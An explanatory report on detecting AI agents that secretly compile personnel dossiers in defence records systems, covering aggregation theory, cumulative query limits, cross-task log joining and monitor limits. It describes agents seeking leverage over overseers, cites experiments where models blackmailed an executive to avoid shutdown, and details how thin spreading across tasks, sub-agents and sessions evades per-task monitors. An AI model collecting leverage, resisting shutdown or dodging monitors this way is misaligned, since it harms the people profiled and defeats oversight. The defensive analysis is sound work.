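# Detecting AI agents that assemble personnel dossiers: purpose limits, query budgets, task-limited views and access-log auditing

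## Personnel records, AI agents and the risk of a hidden dossier

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, programs that let it search a database, open a document or fill in a form. A task is one assignment with a start, an end and a stated aim. In a personnel office, an agent might be asked to check a sergeant's travel claim against her orders, and it would open the claim, the orders and perhaps her leave record. An access is a single reading of all or part of one record about one person, who is the record's subject.

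An agent with ordinary permissions can open many records that are harmless individually and end up with a revealing file on one person. A dossier is a collection of records on one subject that reveals more than any single record and that no task required. Combining permitted pieces of information into something more sensitive is called aggregation. *Information Environment* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes how the digital traces that service members leave can, once aggregated, threaten the members, their families and military operations. The report covers publicly accessible data. Personnel systems hold more intimate material, which an agent working inside them already has permission to read.

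### What the records hold, and why they sit apart

A defence organisation knows more about its people than most employers do. It handles their pay, leave, travel, medical care, family support, discipline and security investigations. Pay records can show debts, and travel records show where someone was and when. Medical readiness records, which track whether a person is fit to deploy, can point to a diagnosis even when they omit it. Family records show marriages, divorces and children, and disciplinary files contain accusations as well as findings. Security clearance files may cover finances, foreign contacts and past drug use.

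These records sit in separate systems largely because separate offices built them at different times for their own work. For health records alone, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, has introduced several electronic systems over three decades, according to GAO findings summarised in *GAO covertly tested 26 requests for service members’ records from the Pentagon* (Glenn, 2026). Other systems are very large. *Military personnel data exposed in breach, agency warns* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the Defense Manpower Data Center as the department's central source for identifying and authenticating its personnel. The center keeps records on more than 60 million troops, veterans, civilian employees, contractors and family members.

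A small number of unauthorised users had access to personal information at that centre between October 2025 and July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Database Breach Exposes Personal Information of More Than 3 Million* (2026). The affected files covered 2.76 million living people. A flaw in a file-sharing system caused the exposure, so limits on what permitted users may read would not have prevented it. The case is still relevant because about nine months passed before the centre discovered the flaw.

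Keeping personnel records in separate systems gives some protection against dossiers, whether or not anyone intended it. A clerk who wants everything on one officer needs an account on each system and the time to search them all, while an agent already connected to six systems through tools can search them in seconds. The Defense Department is also working to make its data easier to reach. Its Chief Digital and AI Office runs data efforts that span 800 sources and reach about 3 million users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). The office's deputy head said that leaders expect components to share and expose their data.

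### One decision at a time

Ordinary access control decides, for each request, whether an account may read a record. The software checks the account's role, the type of record and perhaps the subject's unit, then allows or refuses the request. This is a per-access check, a rule that ignores earlier accesses. It can be written as a function f(agent, record) that returns allow or refuse. An agent that may read each of twelve records may therefore read all twelve, in any order and over any period.

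A cumulative check adds the agent's access history as a third input, giving f(agent, record, history). An agent can then be allowed to read a record on Monday but refused it on Friday because of what it read in between. This requires someone to store the history and decide how far back it goes and whose accesses it includes.

Per-access checks also fail, even without aggregation, when permissions are too broad. Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdogs Allowed Some Improper Access to Whistleblower Files* (2019) reports that GAO auditors examined the Pentagon inspector general's document store for 2016 to 2018 and found many restricted whistleblower records open to staff with no need to know. An agent that inherited such permissions would also be able to open records it did not need.

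GAO returned to the handling of personal records in October 2026, this time examining releases to outsiders. Its auditors posed as a fictitious requester, such as a private attorney, and sent the military services 26 requests for personnel records, some with deliberate flaws. According to Glenn's account of the report (GAO-27-107784), the services processed 18 of them. The Army answered one deliberately incomplete request by releasing personal information that it should have blacked out. GAO cautioned that the test was too small to give an error rate for the department. The services' personnel centres had separately reported 49 improper releases over fiscal years 2021 to 2025, mostly caused by human error and affecting more than 1,000 service members. The department called more than 90 percent of these low-risk administrative mistakes, but GAO could not verify that assessment.

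The GAO work is evidence about how well staff make individual decisions by hand and under backlog. Better staffing would reduce errors in those decisions but do little to prevent a dossier, because a records office that judged every request correctly would still approve twelve individually justified requests that together form one.

### How many agents, and under what rules

The US military is adopting agents quickly, and the clearest measure of that is GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI platform. The platform opened in December 2025 and had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million by the end of August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Three weeks later, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that up to 2 million people were using it each week, whereas perhaps 80,000 had been using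 AI anywhere in the department before the launch (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*).

Counts of agents are rougher. An official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) said in April that personnel had built 100,000 agents on the platform. The Department of War has since put the figure for the platform's first six months at "hundreds of thousands". Building an agent takes no programming. Google Cloud, whose Agent Designer tool runs on GenAI.mil, says that users describe the agent they want in plain language. One of its examples is drafting an award submission.

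None of these totals is a count of agents that can open personnel systems. An agent that drafts award submissions may see only what its user pastes in. The Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, draws on approved process guidance, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of present exposure, but better evidence of how many people can now create an agent, some of whom work with personnel files. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the platform's versions of ChatGPT and Grok may handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government information that is not classified. A person familiar with uses at OpenAI said ChatGPT could help with routine work, including human resources.

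Department of War policy favours connecting AI to more data. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum of January 9, 2026, authorises the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to direct the release of any departmental data to "cleared users with valid purpose", consistent with security guidelines (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum does not define a valid purpose. Any part of the department that denies one of the office's data requests must justify the denial within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who then resolves the matter or escalates it. This rule covers only the office's requests and gives an individual user or agent no right to an answer.

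The memorandum also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not based on statute, which would probably include a cumulative limit on how many records an agent may read. It tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A control that slows agents down will therefore need a strong case to survive.

The department has few staff who might make that case. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that GAO found the department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete.

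### Why an agent might assemble a dossier

A dossier can result from the agent's own aims, a user's misuse of the agent, or careless over-collection.

An agent might pursue such an aim because damaging information about a person gives leverage over that person. Leverage over an official who can cancel the agent's task or switch it off is useful to almost any goal the agent has. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested this in its 2025 agentic misalignment experiments by giving models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown; Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options, and developers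 have since replaced the models, so the figure does not show how often a current agent would do the same. The models also did not need to search for the damaging fact, because it was in the emails they had to read. In personnel systems, such information would more often be scattered, and an agent would have to collect it.

Misuse by people is much better documented. In August 2026 the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Audit of Department of War Privacy Controls over Health Care Data* (2026) examined whether the department prevented users of its health systems from improperly opening the records of well-known people. *Pentagon still failing to secure health records of top officials, audit finds* (Peck, 2026) reports that about 2,600 users had opened the files of 25 such people. Of those users, 1,103 were on neither the approved list nor the watchlist, and nobody investigated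 them. Some may have had good medical or clerical reasons, and an investigation would have established which ones did.

Tax records offer a parallel to personnel records. PJ Media's *IRS Couldn't Detect Suspicious Searches of Politicians, CEOs, and Celebrities* (2026), a commentary that draws on official findings, describes a Treasury inspector general's review of nearly 6 million searches by Internal Revenue Service staff. The review identified 86 suspicious accesses by 52 employees, all still unproven when the inspector general referred them for investigation. The agency had no general control limiting employees to their assigned taxpayers, and its monitoring missed certain searches by partial surname. The commentary also quotes the Justice Department on Charles Littlejohn, a contractor who stole thousands of tax returns. Littlejohn used broad search terms to hide the purpose of his queries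 and moved the files in a way that avoided the checks for large transfers. Someone directing an AI agent could try the same kind of disguise with far less work, since the agent does the searching.

An agent can collect too much data without any motive. One settling a leave dispute may open a whole personnel file because its tool returns whole files, or may check the medical and family systems in case they help. If it keeps notes between tasks, it can build up a collection of extra information about an officer whose name recurs. That officer is then as exposed as if someone had planned the collection, because a later user, an intruder or the agent itself could use it.

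The access log will often look similar in all three cases, since it shows which account read which record and when. The cases are likely to differ in concealment. A careless agent will tend to leave large, visible clusters of reads because it has no reason to spread them out, whereas a deliberate agent or user has a strong incentive to stay below any known limit.

The health and tax audits concerned human users, so they do not show whether any AI agent has covertly compiled a dossier on an employee. A lack of publicised cases would be weak evidence that none has, because an organisation that does not follow up 1,103 unexplained readers of its best-known patients' files could easily miss an agent's unexplained access to an obscure officer's file.

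### A worked case

A fictional example allows each control to be tested against the same behaviour. In it, a defence organisation runs one agent service for routine personnel work. The service handles 400 tasks a day for 30 days and opens five records per task, for a total of 12,000 tasks and 60,000 accesses. The accesses concern 20,000 people, an average of three per person over the month.

During that month the agent also assembles a dossier on one officer. The dossier uses 12 records that none of the agent's tasks requires, drawn from six systems: pay, travel, medical readiness, family, discipline and clearance. The agent's ordinary permissions cover all 12, so every per-access check allows them. The agent reads all 12 during a single task in the concentrated version, and one in each of 12 tasks in the thin version. The thin version is an example of thin spreading, which means taking a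 few extra records in each of many tasks so that no single task looks unusual.

| | Concentrated version | Thin version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks containing extra records | 1 | 12 |
| Extra records in each of those tasks | 12 | 1 |
| All records read in each of those tasks | 17 | 6 |
| Extra records about the officer over 30 days | 12 | 12 |

A ceiling of ten records per task would stop a task with 17 accesses, which is more than three times the normal size. A task with six is hard to distinguish from normal work because, although every legitimate task in the example has exactly five accesses, real tasks vary and many legitimate ones would need six or more. Only one task in a thousand is affected. If the affected tasks fall on 12 different days, the agent's daily total rises from 2,000 accesses to 2,001 on each of those days.

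When accesses are counted by subject instead, an officer who would otherwise have had the average of three has 15 in both versions.

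## When permitted accesses add up to a dossier

Counting by subject shows that the agent in the worked case read 15 records about one officer, but not whether 15 is too many. Judging that requires an account of what makes a collection more sensitive than its parts. Database researchers working on military systems developed such an account decades before AI agents existed.

Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1990s guide from the US National Computer Security Center, adopt a definition from Teresa Lunt's 1989 paper *Aggregation and Inference: Facts and Fallacies*. Aggregation occurs when an organisation explicitly treats a collection of items as more sensitive than any item in it. If s(r) is the sensitivity that the organisation assigns to a record r, and s(C) the sensitivity it assigns to a collection C, the problem arises when

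s(C) > max s(r), with the maximum taken over every record r in C.

A clerk's permissions may then cover every record in C without covering C.

The word "explicitly" is important to the definition because software cannot derive s(C) from the data. Somebody has to decide that these records together deserve more protection than each does alone. As Ashby and colleagues point out, a database has no aggregate to protect until somebody sets that policy.

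A dossier must also be a collection that no task required. A security investigator's file on an officer under investigation is an aggregate, and probably a very sensitive one, but the investigator's task calls for it. A control against dossiers therefore has to establish how much an agent has collected about a person and whether the work needed it. An access log is far more useful for measuring how much was collected than for judging whether it was needed.

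### Aggregation, inference and leakage

Inference means deducing a hidden fact from visible ones. Ashby and colleagues describe a formal version by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. It divides the database, for each user, into a visible set and an invisible set. A third set, the known, holds everything the user has learned from earlier queries or from outside. An inference problem exists when the known and invisible sets overlap. Suppose an agent may read an officer's leave and travel records but not the medical file. Repeated trips to a town with a cancer hospital, each matching a day of sick leave, point to a diagnosis recorded in that file.

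Aggregation does not require inference. An agent that reads records of an officer's debts, divorce and disciplinary history already has the sensitive facts, and the danger is that it has them together. People confuse aggregation with inference partly because organisations often restrict a collection to block an inference.

Ashby and colleagues consider a general solution to the inference problem impossible, because no database can account for outside knowledge and human reasoning. Many researchers made the problem manageable by assuming that users know only what the database contains. That assumption was weak for people and is weaker for language models, which have general knowledge of hospitals, military careers and debt. This is a practical reason to limit what an agent collects, since an organisation can count what the agent has read but cannot list everything it might deduce.

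Leakage is a separate problem, in which information reaches someone outside the group entitled to it. The Army leaked unredacted personal details when it released them to GAO's fictitious requester, and this required no aggregation. A dossier may never leave the organisation. A filter on outgoing messages could catch an agent that emails a medical record to a stranger, but it would not detect twelve records accumulating in the agent's own notes.

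The older research that Ashby and colleagues survey dealt with people who lacked the clearance for classified information. It did not cover cleared staff who had no job-related need for a particular record. The agent in the worked case is like those staff, since its permissions cover all twelve records. The definitions from that research still apply to the agent, but techniques that depend on withholding a clearance mostly do not.

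### Quantity and association

A collection can become sensitive because of how many similar items it holds, which is called cardinal aggregation. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory, which the agency treats as classified even though each entry is unclassified. Ashby and colleagues add a list of Army units and the record of a communications network's faults. An attacker gains very little from knowing about one broken circuit, but the full record may reveal a single remaining link whose loss would bring the network down.

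A collection can also become sensitive because it connects different kinds of item, which is called data association. A list of names is harmless, and so is a list of salaries or diagnoses with no names attached, but joining a name to a diagnosis creates a sensitive fact. Database designers can address this well by putting the connection in a separate table with stricter permissions.

The remedy depends on keeping some users out of the table that links the records. It does little against an agent that is allowed to read every system involved, because each personnel record names its subject and the agent can use the names to match the records itself. A travel claim, for example, can't be settled without the traveller's name.

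Ashby and colleagues found no general remedy for users who gather too large a quantity of individually permitted entries, and they report that some researchers thought policies that limit quantity were fundamentally unsound. If single entries stay open so that people can work efficiently, a patient user may be able to collect them all.

A dossier on one officer works mainly by association, joining pay to travel, discipline and health. Quantity also matters, because a year of travel claims reveals a routine and not just a single trip. Counting records is therefore a crude measure, since ten monthly pay statements probably reveal less than one pay statement, one medical record and one disciplinary finding. Total volume is an even cruder measure, which would catch an agent copying the whole staff directory but would barely register the thin version of the worked case.

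### The cost of combining scattered facts

Keeping personnel systems separate protected people partly because combining records took human time. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a language-model auditing agent that assembled people's profiles from public traces, starting with minimal identifying information. Each profile took less than ten minutes and cost under three dollars. The profiles were more than 90 percent factually accurate, and the agent did better than human analysts.

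Chen and colleagues sort what such an agent finds into tiers by how much work the model must do. Some facts, such as an email address, appear outright. Others must be inferred, in the sense used above, from a single source. The deepest tier, which they call aggregated mosaic information, consists of patterns that emerge only when the agent combines several sources.

The study used public data, so it does not measure what an agent would do inside a personnel system. Combining records might be easier there, because official records carry reliable identifiers, while many people on the web share a name. But an internal agent also works under permissions and logging that don't apply to a stranger searching the web. The result still weakens the case for relying on the effort of combining records as a protection. If the cost carried over, profiling all 20,000 people in the worked case would cost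 less than $60,000. The error rate of nearly one fact in ten is also a concern for the people profiled, because it would leave false statements in many files.

### How many pieces make a mosaic?

The standard objection to any rule about collections is that nobody can say when it begins to apply. Ashby and colleagues illustrate this problem with an imaginary technology company. Each employee's degree subject is harmless on its own, but the whole list would reveal which critical technologies the company works on. They ask whether the list becomes sensitive at ten employees or at ten percent of them, and conclude that someone must state explicit criteria.

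Lawyers call this problem the mosaic theory. US agencies have used it to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that a harmless document could complete a picture for an enemy. A commentary at Just Security, an online forum on national security law, quotes the legal scholar David Pozen explaining that items of little use alone can gain significance in combination. It adds that the government has made the argument more often since September 11, 2001. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts the idea as true and observes that people usually offer it as an argument.

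Pozen thought the mosaic argument dangerous. *Sum of Its Parts*, a WNYC Studios radio interview that preceded his article in the *Yale Law Journal*, summarises his view that such claims are by their nature especially prone to abuse. An agency can say that any document might complete an adversary's picture, and a requester who cannot know what the adversary already has cannot prove otherwise. A security office could use a vague rule against dossiers in the same way, for example to refuse an auditor who asks for awkward records. An employer does have one advantage over an agency resisting disclosure. The agency has to guess what an adversary knows, while an employer with complete access logs can look up which records its agent has read.

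The most detailed version of the objection comes from the law of police searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and courts had traditionally judged each step of an investigation separately. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that tracking a car by GPS for 28 days was a search, even though watching it on a single trip would not be. One appeals judge rejected that reasoning because "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero," as quoted in the legal forum Lawfare. In 2012, five Supreme Court justices expressed sympathy with the court's reasoning in *United States v. Jones*.

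The arithmetic assumes that sensitivity adds up item by item, which the salary example refutes. A snoop learns nothing useful from a name or a number alone, but does from the two together. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, the law professor Kerr (2012) raises an objection that is harder to answer. He grants that the worry behind the theory is legitimate but argues that courts could not apply the theory coherently. If 28 days of tracking is too much, he asks, what about 14, or 3.6? Does a tracker that records for one hour a day over 28 days count as 28 days or 28 hours? Suppose the limit is seven days, and police track a suspect for five days, give up, and return years later for three more. Whether they have exceeded the limit depends on whether the old surveillance still counts. It is similarly unclear how to count tracking when state and federal investigators each follow the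 same car for five days, or when police combine GPS, phone records and visual surveillance.

Courts did struggle with the mosaic theory. Tokson's *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (2020) described lower courts that disagreed about whether to accept it at all. Some researchers looked for a technical answer. In *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin described a paper he wrote with colleagues in law and computing, which used machine learning to study when a mosaic forms. Kerr also criticised this approach.

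In June 2026 the Supreme Court of the United States held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police investigating a robbery had conducted a search when they obtained at most two hours of phone location data from Google. The Court declined to draw a line based on duration, holding that the protection does not depend on how much information the government takes. An earlier ruling had concerned days or months of location records, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, from the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the decision may in practice end the mosaic theory in this area of law.

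The ruling resembles Kerr's earlier recommendation to treat a worrying step as always a search or never one. None of these cases concerned an organisation reading its own personnel files, but an employer could apply a similar rule by requiring a separate justification every time an agent opens a security clearance file. That is reasonable for a small class of very sensitive records. Requiring it for all 60,000 accesses in the worked case would stop routine work and still miss a dossier built from records that each had a plausible justification.

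Kerr argues against judges drawing these lines partly because Congress can do it better, since a legislature can choose an arbitrary number and amend it later. That argument is also the best reply to his objection, because an organisation setting rules for its own agents is in the legislature's position. It can allow an agent eight records about one person and require a supervisor's approval for a ninth without deriving the limit from constitutional principle. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) argued for the same approach to databases in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, proposing that designers should be able to name the specific secrets that need protection against excessive disclosure. A policy can thus list forbidden combinations or set thresholds before an agent starts work.

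Somebody then has to resolve Kerr's puzzles by choosing settings. The choices matter a good deal, for example when the agent in the thin version of the worked case spaces its 12 extra reads evenly over the month.

| Kerr's question | The setting for personnel records | Effect in the thin version |
|---|---|---|
| How long is too long, and do old observations fade? | The period over which accesses count | A seven-day period contains about 3 of the 12 extra records |
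| Do different surveillance methods add together? | Whether all systems share one total | Separate totals for six systems average 2 extra records each |
| Do separate investigations add together? | Whether all tasks share one total | A total for each task contains 1 extra record |
| Does occasional recording count in full? | Whether to count readings or distinct records | Both give 12, because the agent reads each record once |

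An agent or user who knows an arbitrary threshold can stop just short of it. Some legitimate work will also cross it, since settling the affairs of a soldier who has died may require pay, family, medical and travel records in one afternoon. These problems are reasons to allow exceptions and choose the numbers carefully, but they don't refute the basic reply.

### Why checking each run separately can fail

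A rule about collections still needs a monitor that can enforce it. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) work out which rules a given monitor can enforce on an AI agent. In their setup, the agent carries out a task through a series of tool calls, and a guard approves or blocks each call. A complete series is called a run. They ask when a run, or a pair of runs, can pass every individual check and still break the organisation's overall policy.

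Some policy violations can be detected from a single run. For example, an agent violates the policy "Disclose no more than three calendar entries" as soon as it discloses a fourth, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. A guard that keeps a running total will catch this, but one that checks each call in isolation will miss it because the fourth disclosure looks like the first.

Other policies are relational, meaning that a violation shows up only when someone compares runs. The main example is a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free or busy but must not let the reason for a busy period affect what it offers. With identical free and busy times, the assistant might offer slot 10 when a busy block is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when that block is a confidential interview. Both slots are free, so either offer is acceptable by itself, but the difference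 reveals that the reason influenced the output.

Pandey and colleagues write the rule as a condition on every pair of runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low(t) is the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs, and hi(t) is the sensitive context the agent may read. The function D selects the part of that context that the purpose authorises the agent to use, in this case the free and busy times. obs(t) is what the agent discloses, and α keeps only the features of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as which slots the agent offers. If two runs have the same ordinary inputs and the same authorised context, their disclosures must match in those features.

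The impossibility result has a short proof. A run tested alone can only be compared with itself, and it always makes the same disclosure as itself, so every run obeys the rule when taken alone. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot raise an alarm about any run, and it misses every violation of this kind. This holds however capable the monitor is, so replacing it with a better model does not help.

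The condition about false alarms is essential because a monitor that blocked every disclosure made after an agent read a confidential reason would stop all the violations, but also much legitimate scheduling. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants to detect relational violations can accept false alarms, audit the agent offline under varied conditions, or compare runs during operation. A designer can also prevent the violation by producing the disclosure from the authorised information alone.

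Language models' outputs vary at random, so an assistant may offer slot 10 once and slot 11 the next time for no reason connected with the interview. One pair of differing runs therefore proves little. The auditor needs repeated samples from both situations, and even these provide only statistical evidence.

The researchers also scored the published designs of six guard systems for agents against eight classes of violation. They did not run the software, and they gave every design the benefit of the doubt. Simple approval of each tool call covered none of the classes. The two strongest designs, Fides and SAFEFLOW, covered seven. All six missed relational purpose violations, because none compares one run with another.

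### The judges and the live agent

Pandey and colleagues then tested whether language models would detect the scheduling violation. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each judged ten scenarios three times. When the judges examined the assistant's actions one at a time, eight of them blocked nothing in any of the 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in three trials, but it also did so in one of 30 trials of a harmless version, so its blocks probably reflect general caution. All nine judges blocked an obvious violation, forwarding material to an outsider, in all 30 trials, so general leniency doesn't explain why they missed the scheduling violation.

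Eight of the nine models flagged the violation every time when given both runs side by side. Llama-4-Maverick flagged it 17 times out of 30, so a model can have the right evidence and still miss the violation.

Given the theorem, it is unsurprising that judges who saw single actions did poorly, since they lacked the evidence they needed. The result for matched pairs is easier to overrate. The models received two runs that differed only in the hidden reason, whereas an organisation would have to create such pairs, probably by rerunning a task with one fact changed. The published results also don't include a false-alarm rate for judges shown two harmless runs.

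Comparing runs works only if the auditor compares features that matter to the policy. Other differences can cause false alarms, as happened in the same paper's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first analysis indicated a leak, but the researchers checked the raw outputs and found that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their software had counted a difference in wording. The model showed no dependence on the hidden reason in 80 scheduling episodes, which puts the violation rate at no more than 3.7 percent with 95 percent confidence.

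A separate experiment tested the simpler kind of policy, a limit on cumulative disclosure. An agent running on the open model Qwen3-30B handled a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own but the total was limited. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the task's declared purpose, it did so in 20 of 60, no measurable improvement. A guard that kept a running total and refused disclosures beyond the limit had no violations in 60 runs, and it blocked none of the 120 control runs in which the agent behaved properly. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the violation rate depends heavily on the model.

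### Excess collection and hidden use

Collecting too many records about a person is the same kind of violation as exceeding the calendar ceiling. Suppose the policy allows an agent to read at most k records about any subject in 30 days. The access that brings the total to k + 1 is a definite breach, and a monitor with a complete history can identify it when it happens, without comparing alternative versions of events. The impossibility theorem therefore does not show that dossiers are undetectable.

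The monitor does need enough memory to keep a total across tasks. The guard in the Qwen3-30B experiment kept its total only within a single run. Like any per-task ceiling, a guard of that design could catch the concentrated version of the worked case, but it would miss the version spread thinly across tasks because its total would reset to zero for each one. Carrying the total over should fix this, because a month of tasks can be treated as one long run. Pandey and colleagues did not test this fix, so its effectiveness is an inference from the structure of the problem.

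An agent can also misuse information it was permitted to read by carrying it from one task into another. For example, an agent that recommends officers for an overseas post may be allowed to consider only their qualifications and availability, but have properly read one officer's disciplinary file during an earlier task. If it now ranks that officer lower because of the file, its recommendation may still look sensible, and the log will contain no improper access. To detect the file's influence, an auditor would have to repeat the recommendation many times, changing the file and holding everything else fixed.

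The wording of a collection rule can introduce the same difficulty without anyone noticing. The rule "An agent's choice of records must depend only on its task" is relational, though it sounds stricter than a ceiling. Checking it means determining whether the agent would have opened the same records if, say, the officer had no authority to shut it down. A ceiling on records per subject depends less on the agent's reasons, and a monitor can enforce it from the log.

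## Linking accesses spread across many tasks

Enforcing a limit on how many records an agent reads about one person requires a log that covers every system the agent reads, but each system logs only its own activity. The pay system logs who opened pay records, the medical system logs who opened medical files, and the platform that runs the agent logs tasks. An auditor with only one of these logs cannot tell that a dozen small reads across the systems all concerned one officer.

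Thin spreading takes advantage of this. The agent in the worked case divides its extra reads among tasks, and it could also divide them among days, agent identities or the users it works for. It cannot divide them among subjects, because twelve records about twelve people are not a dossier on anyone. Whether the spreading succeeds therefore depends on the counting unit, which is what the monitor totals accesses by, such as task, day or subject.

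*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which an AI agent carried out 80 to 90 percent of an intrusion. The attackers split the operation across many sessions and sub-agents and presented it as authorised security testing, so each step looked harmless. Although this case involved a break-in, the same method would work just as well for assembling a dossier from records an agent is permitted to read.

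### Counting by task, agent, user or subject

Extra accesses stand out when their number is large compared with the ordinary variation in the count. If accesses arrive independently, a count that averages μ has a standard deviation of about √μ, so twelve extra accesses raise the expected count by about 12/√μ standard deviations.

The agent service makes 60,000 accesses in the month, so the standard deviation is √60,000, or about 245. Twelve extra accesses are about a twentieth of that, too few to notice in the total. Real workloads vary more than the formula assumes, because transfers and pay errors come in waves, so the extra accesses are even harder to detect. For the officer, μ is about 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.7, so the same twelve accesses amount to about seven standard deviations.

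For the other units, suppose 20 agents with separate identities share the service's work equally, and 100 clerks each send the service the same number of tasks. One of the agents makes all the extra reads while working on tasks for 12 different clerks.

| Counting unit | Monthly count in the thin version | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 6 instead of 5, in 12 tasks | One assignment that reads far more than its kind needs | A few extra reads in each of many tasks |
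| Agent identity | 3,012 instead of 3,000 | One agent that reads much more than its peers | Small collections, and reads divided among agents |
| User | 601 instead of 600, for 12 clerks | A person using agents to collect on a large scale | An agent that collects across many users' tasks |
| Service | 60,012 instead of 60,000 | Bulk copying | Almost anything smaller |
| Subject | 15 instead of 3 | Concentrated reading about one person, by any route | Shallow collection about many people |

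The figure of seven standard deviations is too high, because accesses to one person's records tend to come in clusters. If all five accesses in a legitimate task concern the same person, a typical subject appears in 0.6 tasks a month, with five accesses each time. The standard deviation for a subject then rises from 1.7 to about 3.9, so the twelve extra reads equal only about three standard deviations.

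Counting the distinct tasks that touch a person's records largely avoids this problem. In the thin version, the officer appears in about 12.6 tasks, where 0.6 would be normal. In the concentrated version, the officer appears in only one extra task, but that task contains 17 reads and stands out on its own. An agent that wants twelve extra records must either take many in one task or touch the same person in many tasks, and a monitor that counts both reads per task and tasks per person can watch for either.

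Counting reads by two units at once, such as clerk and subject, can make unusual access easier to detect, but each narrower unit also gives the agent another way to spread its reads. With 100 clerks and 20,000 subjects, the average number of reads for any one clerk about any one subject is 0.03 a month, so a clerk whose tasks produced twelve reads about one officer would be very conspicuous. This count misses the agent in the table because each of the 12 clerks has only one extra read about the officer, and single reads are common.

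An agent can also learn about an officer from other people's records. A spouse's family file lists the same address and children, and a commander's correspondence may describe the officer's disciplinary case. A monitor can count accesses to linked people's records together, but a group has more legitimate accesses than an individual, so the extra reads stand out less.

### What the joined log has to record

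A joined access log combines access records from several systems and matches them by agent, task and subject. Each entry needs enough detail to support the counts above and to let an investigator check an alert.

| Entry | What the monitor or investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Tell one agent from another, and agents from people |
| User the agent acts for | See whether one person's tasks account for the extra reads |
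| Chain of delegation | Trace a sub-agent's read to the task that started it |
| Task number | Check whether the assignment needed the record |
| Subject | Add up reads about one person across systems |
| Fields read | Distinguish a work telephone number from a diagnosis |
| Time | Apply a counting period and put the reads in order |

Of the entries needed to link accesses, ordinary logs are least likely to contain the chain of delegation. An agent handling an officer's relocation may start one sub-agent to book travel and another to arrange family housing. If each sub-agent receives a new task number and the log doesn't record its parent, the parent can spread extra reads across any number of sub-agents. The log therefore has to record the original task number for every sub-agent in the chain.

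Existing login technology can carry some of this information. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access on a user's behalf, through a digital token that the program presents to each system. An extension called token exchange lets the token name the user, the agent now acting and earlier agents in the chain. According to *Back to the Future*, a commentary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a newer specification called Transaction Tokens aims to carry the details of an authorisation through a chain of people and agents and to narrow the permission at each step.

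In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) survey research systems that use signed credentials to tie a sub-agent's authority to one particular call, or that make it mathematically impossible for a sub-agent to widen the permissions it receives. They find that the common industry protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other standardise only logins and coarse permissions.

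The log's subject entry must list everyone whose data a query returned. An agent that requests a roster of 200 people has made 200 accesses. If the log recorded only one query and no names, the agent could read about a particular officer through larger searches without the log showing it.

The system that holds the records should write the log entry, because an agent that reports its own reads can leave some out. A security company's co-founder makes this argument in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), noting that agents have weakened their own monitoring before and that an agent's account of its actions is only a claim. But the medical system does not know the agent's task number, so the platform that assigns tasks can issue a signed token at the start of each task, which the agent must present but cannot alter.

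### Whether to watch requests instead

Azarafrooz argues that defenders should concentrate on the requests that agents receive. An attacker's goal G leads to a request I, the request leads to execution E, and execution leaves a log L. Each step can lose information about the goal but cannot add any, so

I(G; I) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L),

where I(X; Y) measures how much Y reveals about X. Someone reading the request "summarise this file and send it to this address" learns the plan before anything happens.

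The inequality holds only if the goal enters through the request. That assumption is reasonable when a person is misusing an agent. But an agent that collects records for its own reasons may be working from an ordinary request, for example to settle a travel claim, that doesn't mention the officer. In that case, the agent's reads are better evidence of its goal than the request is.

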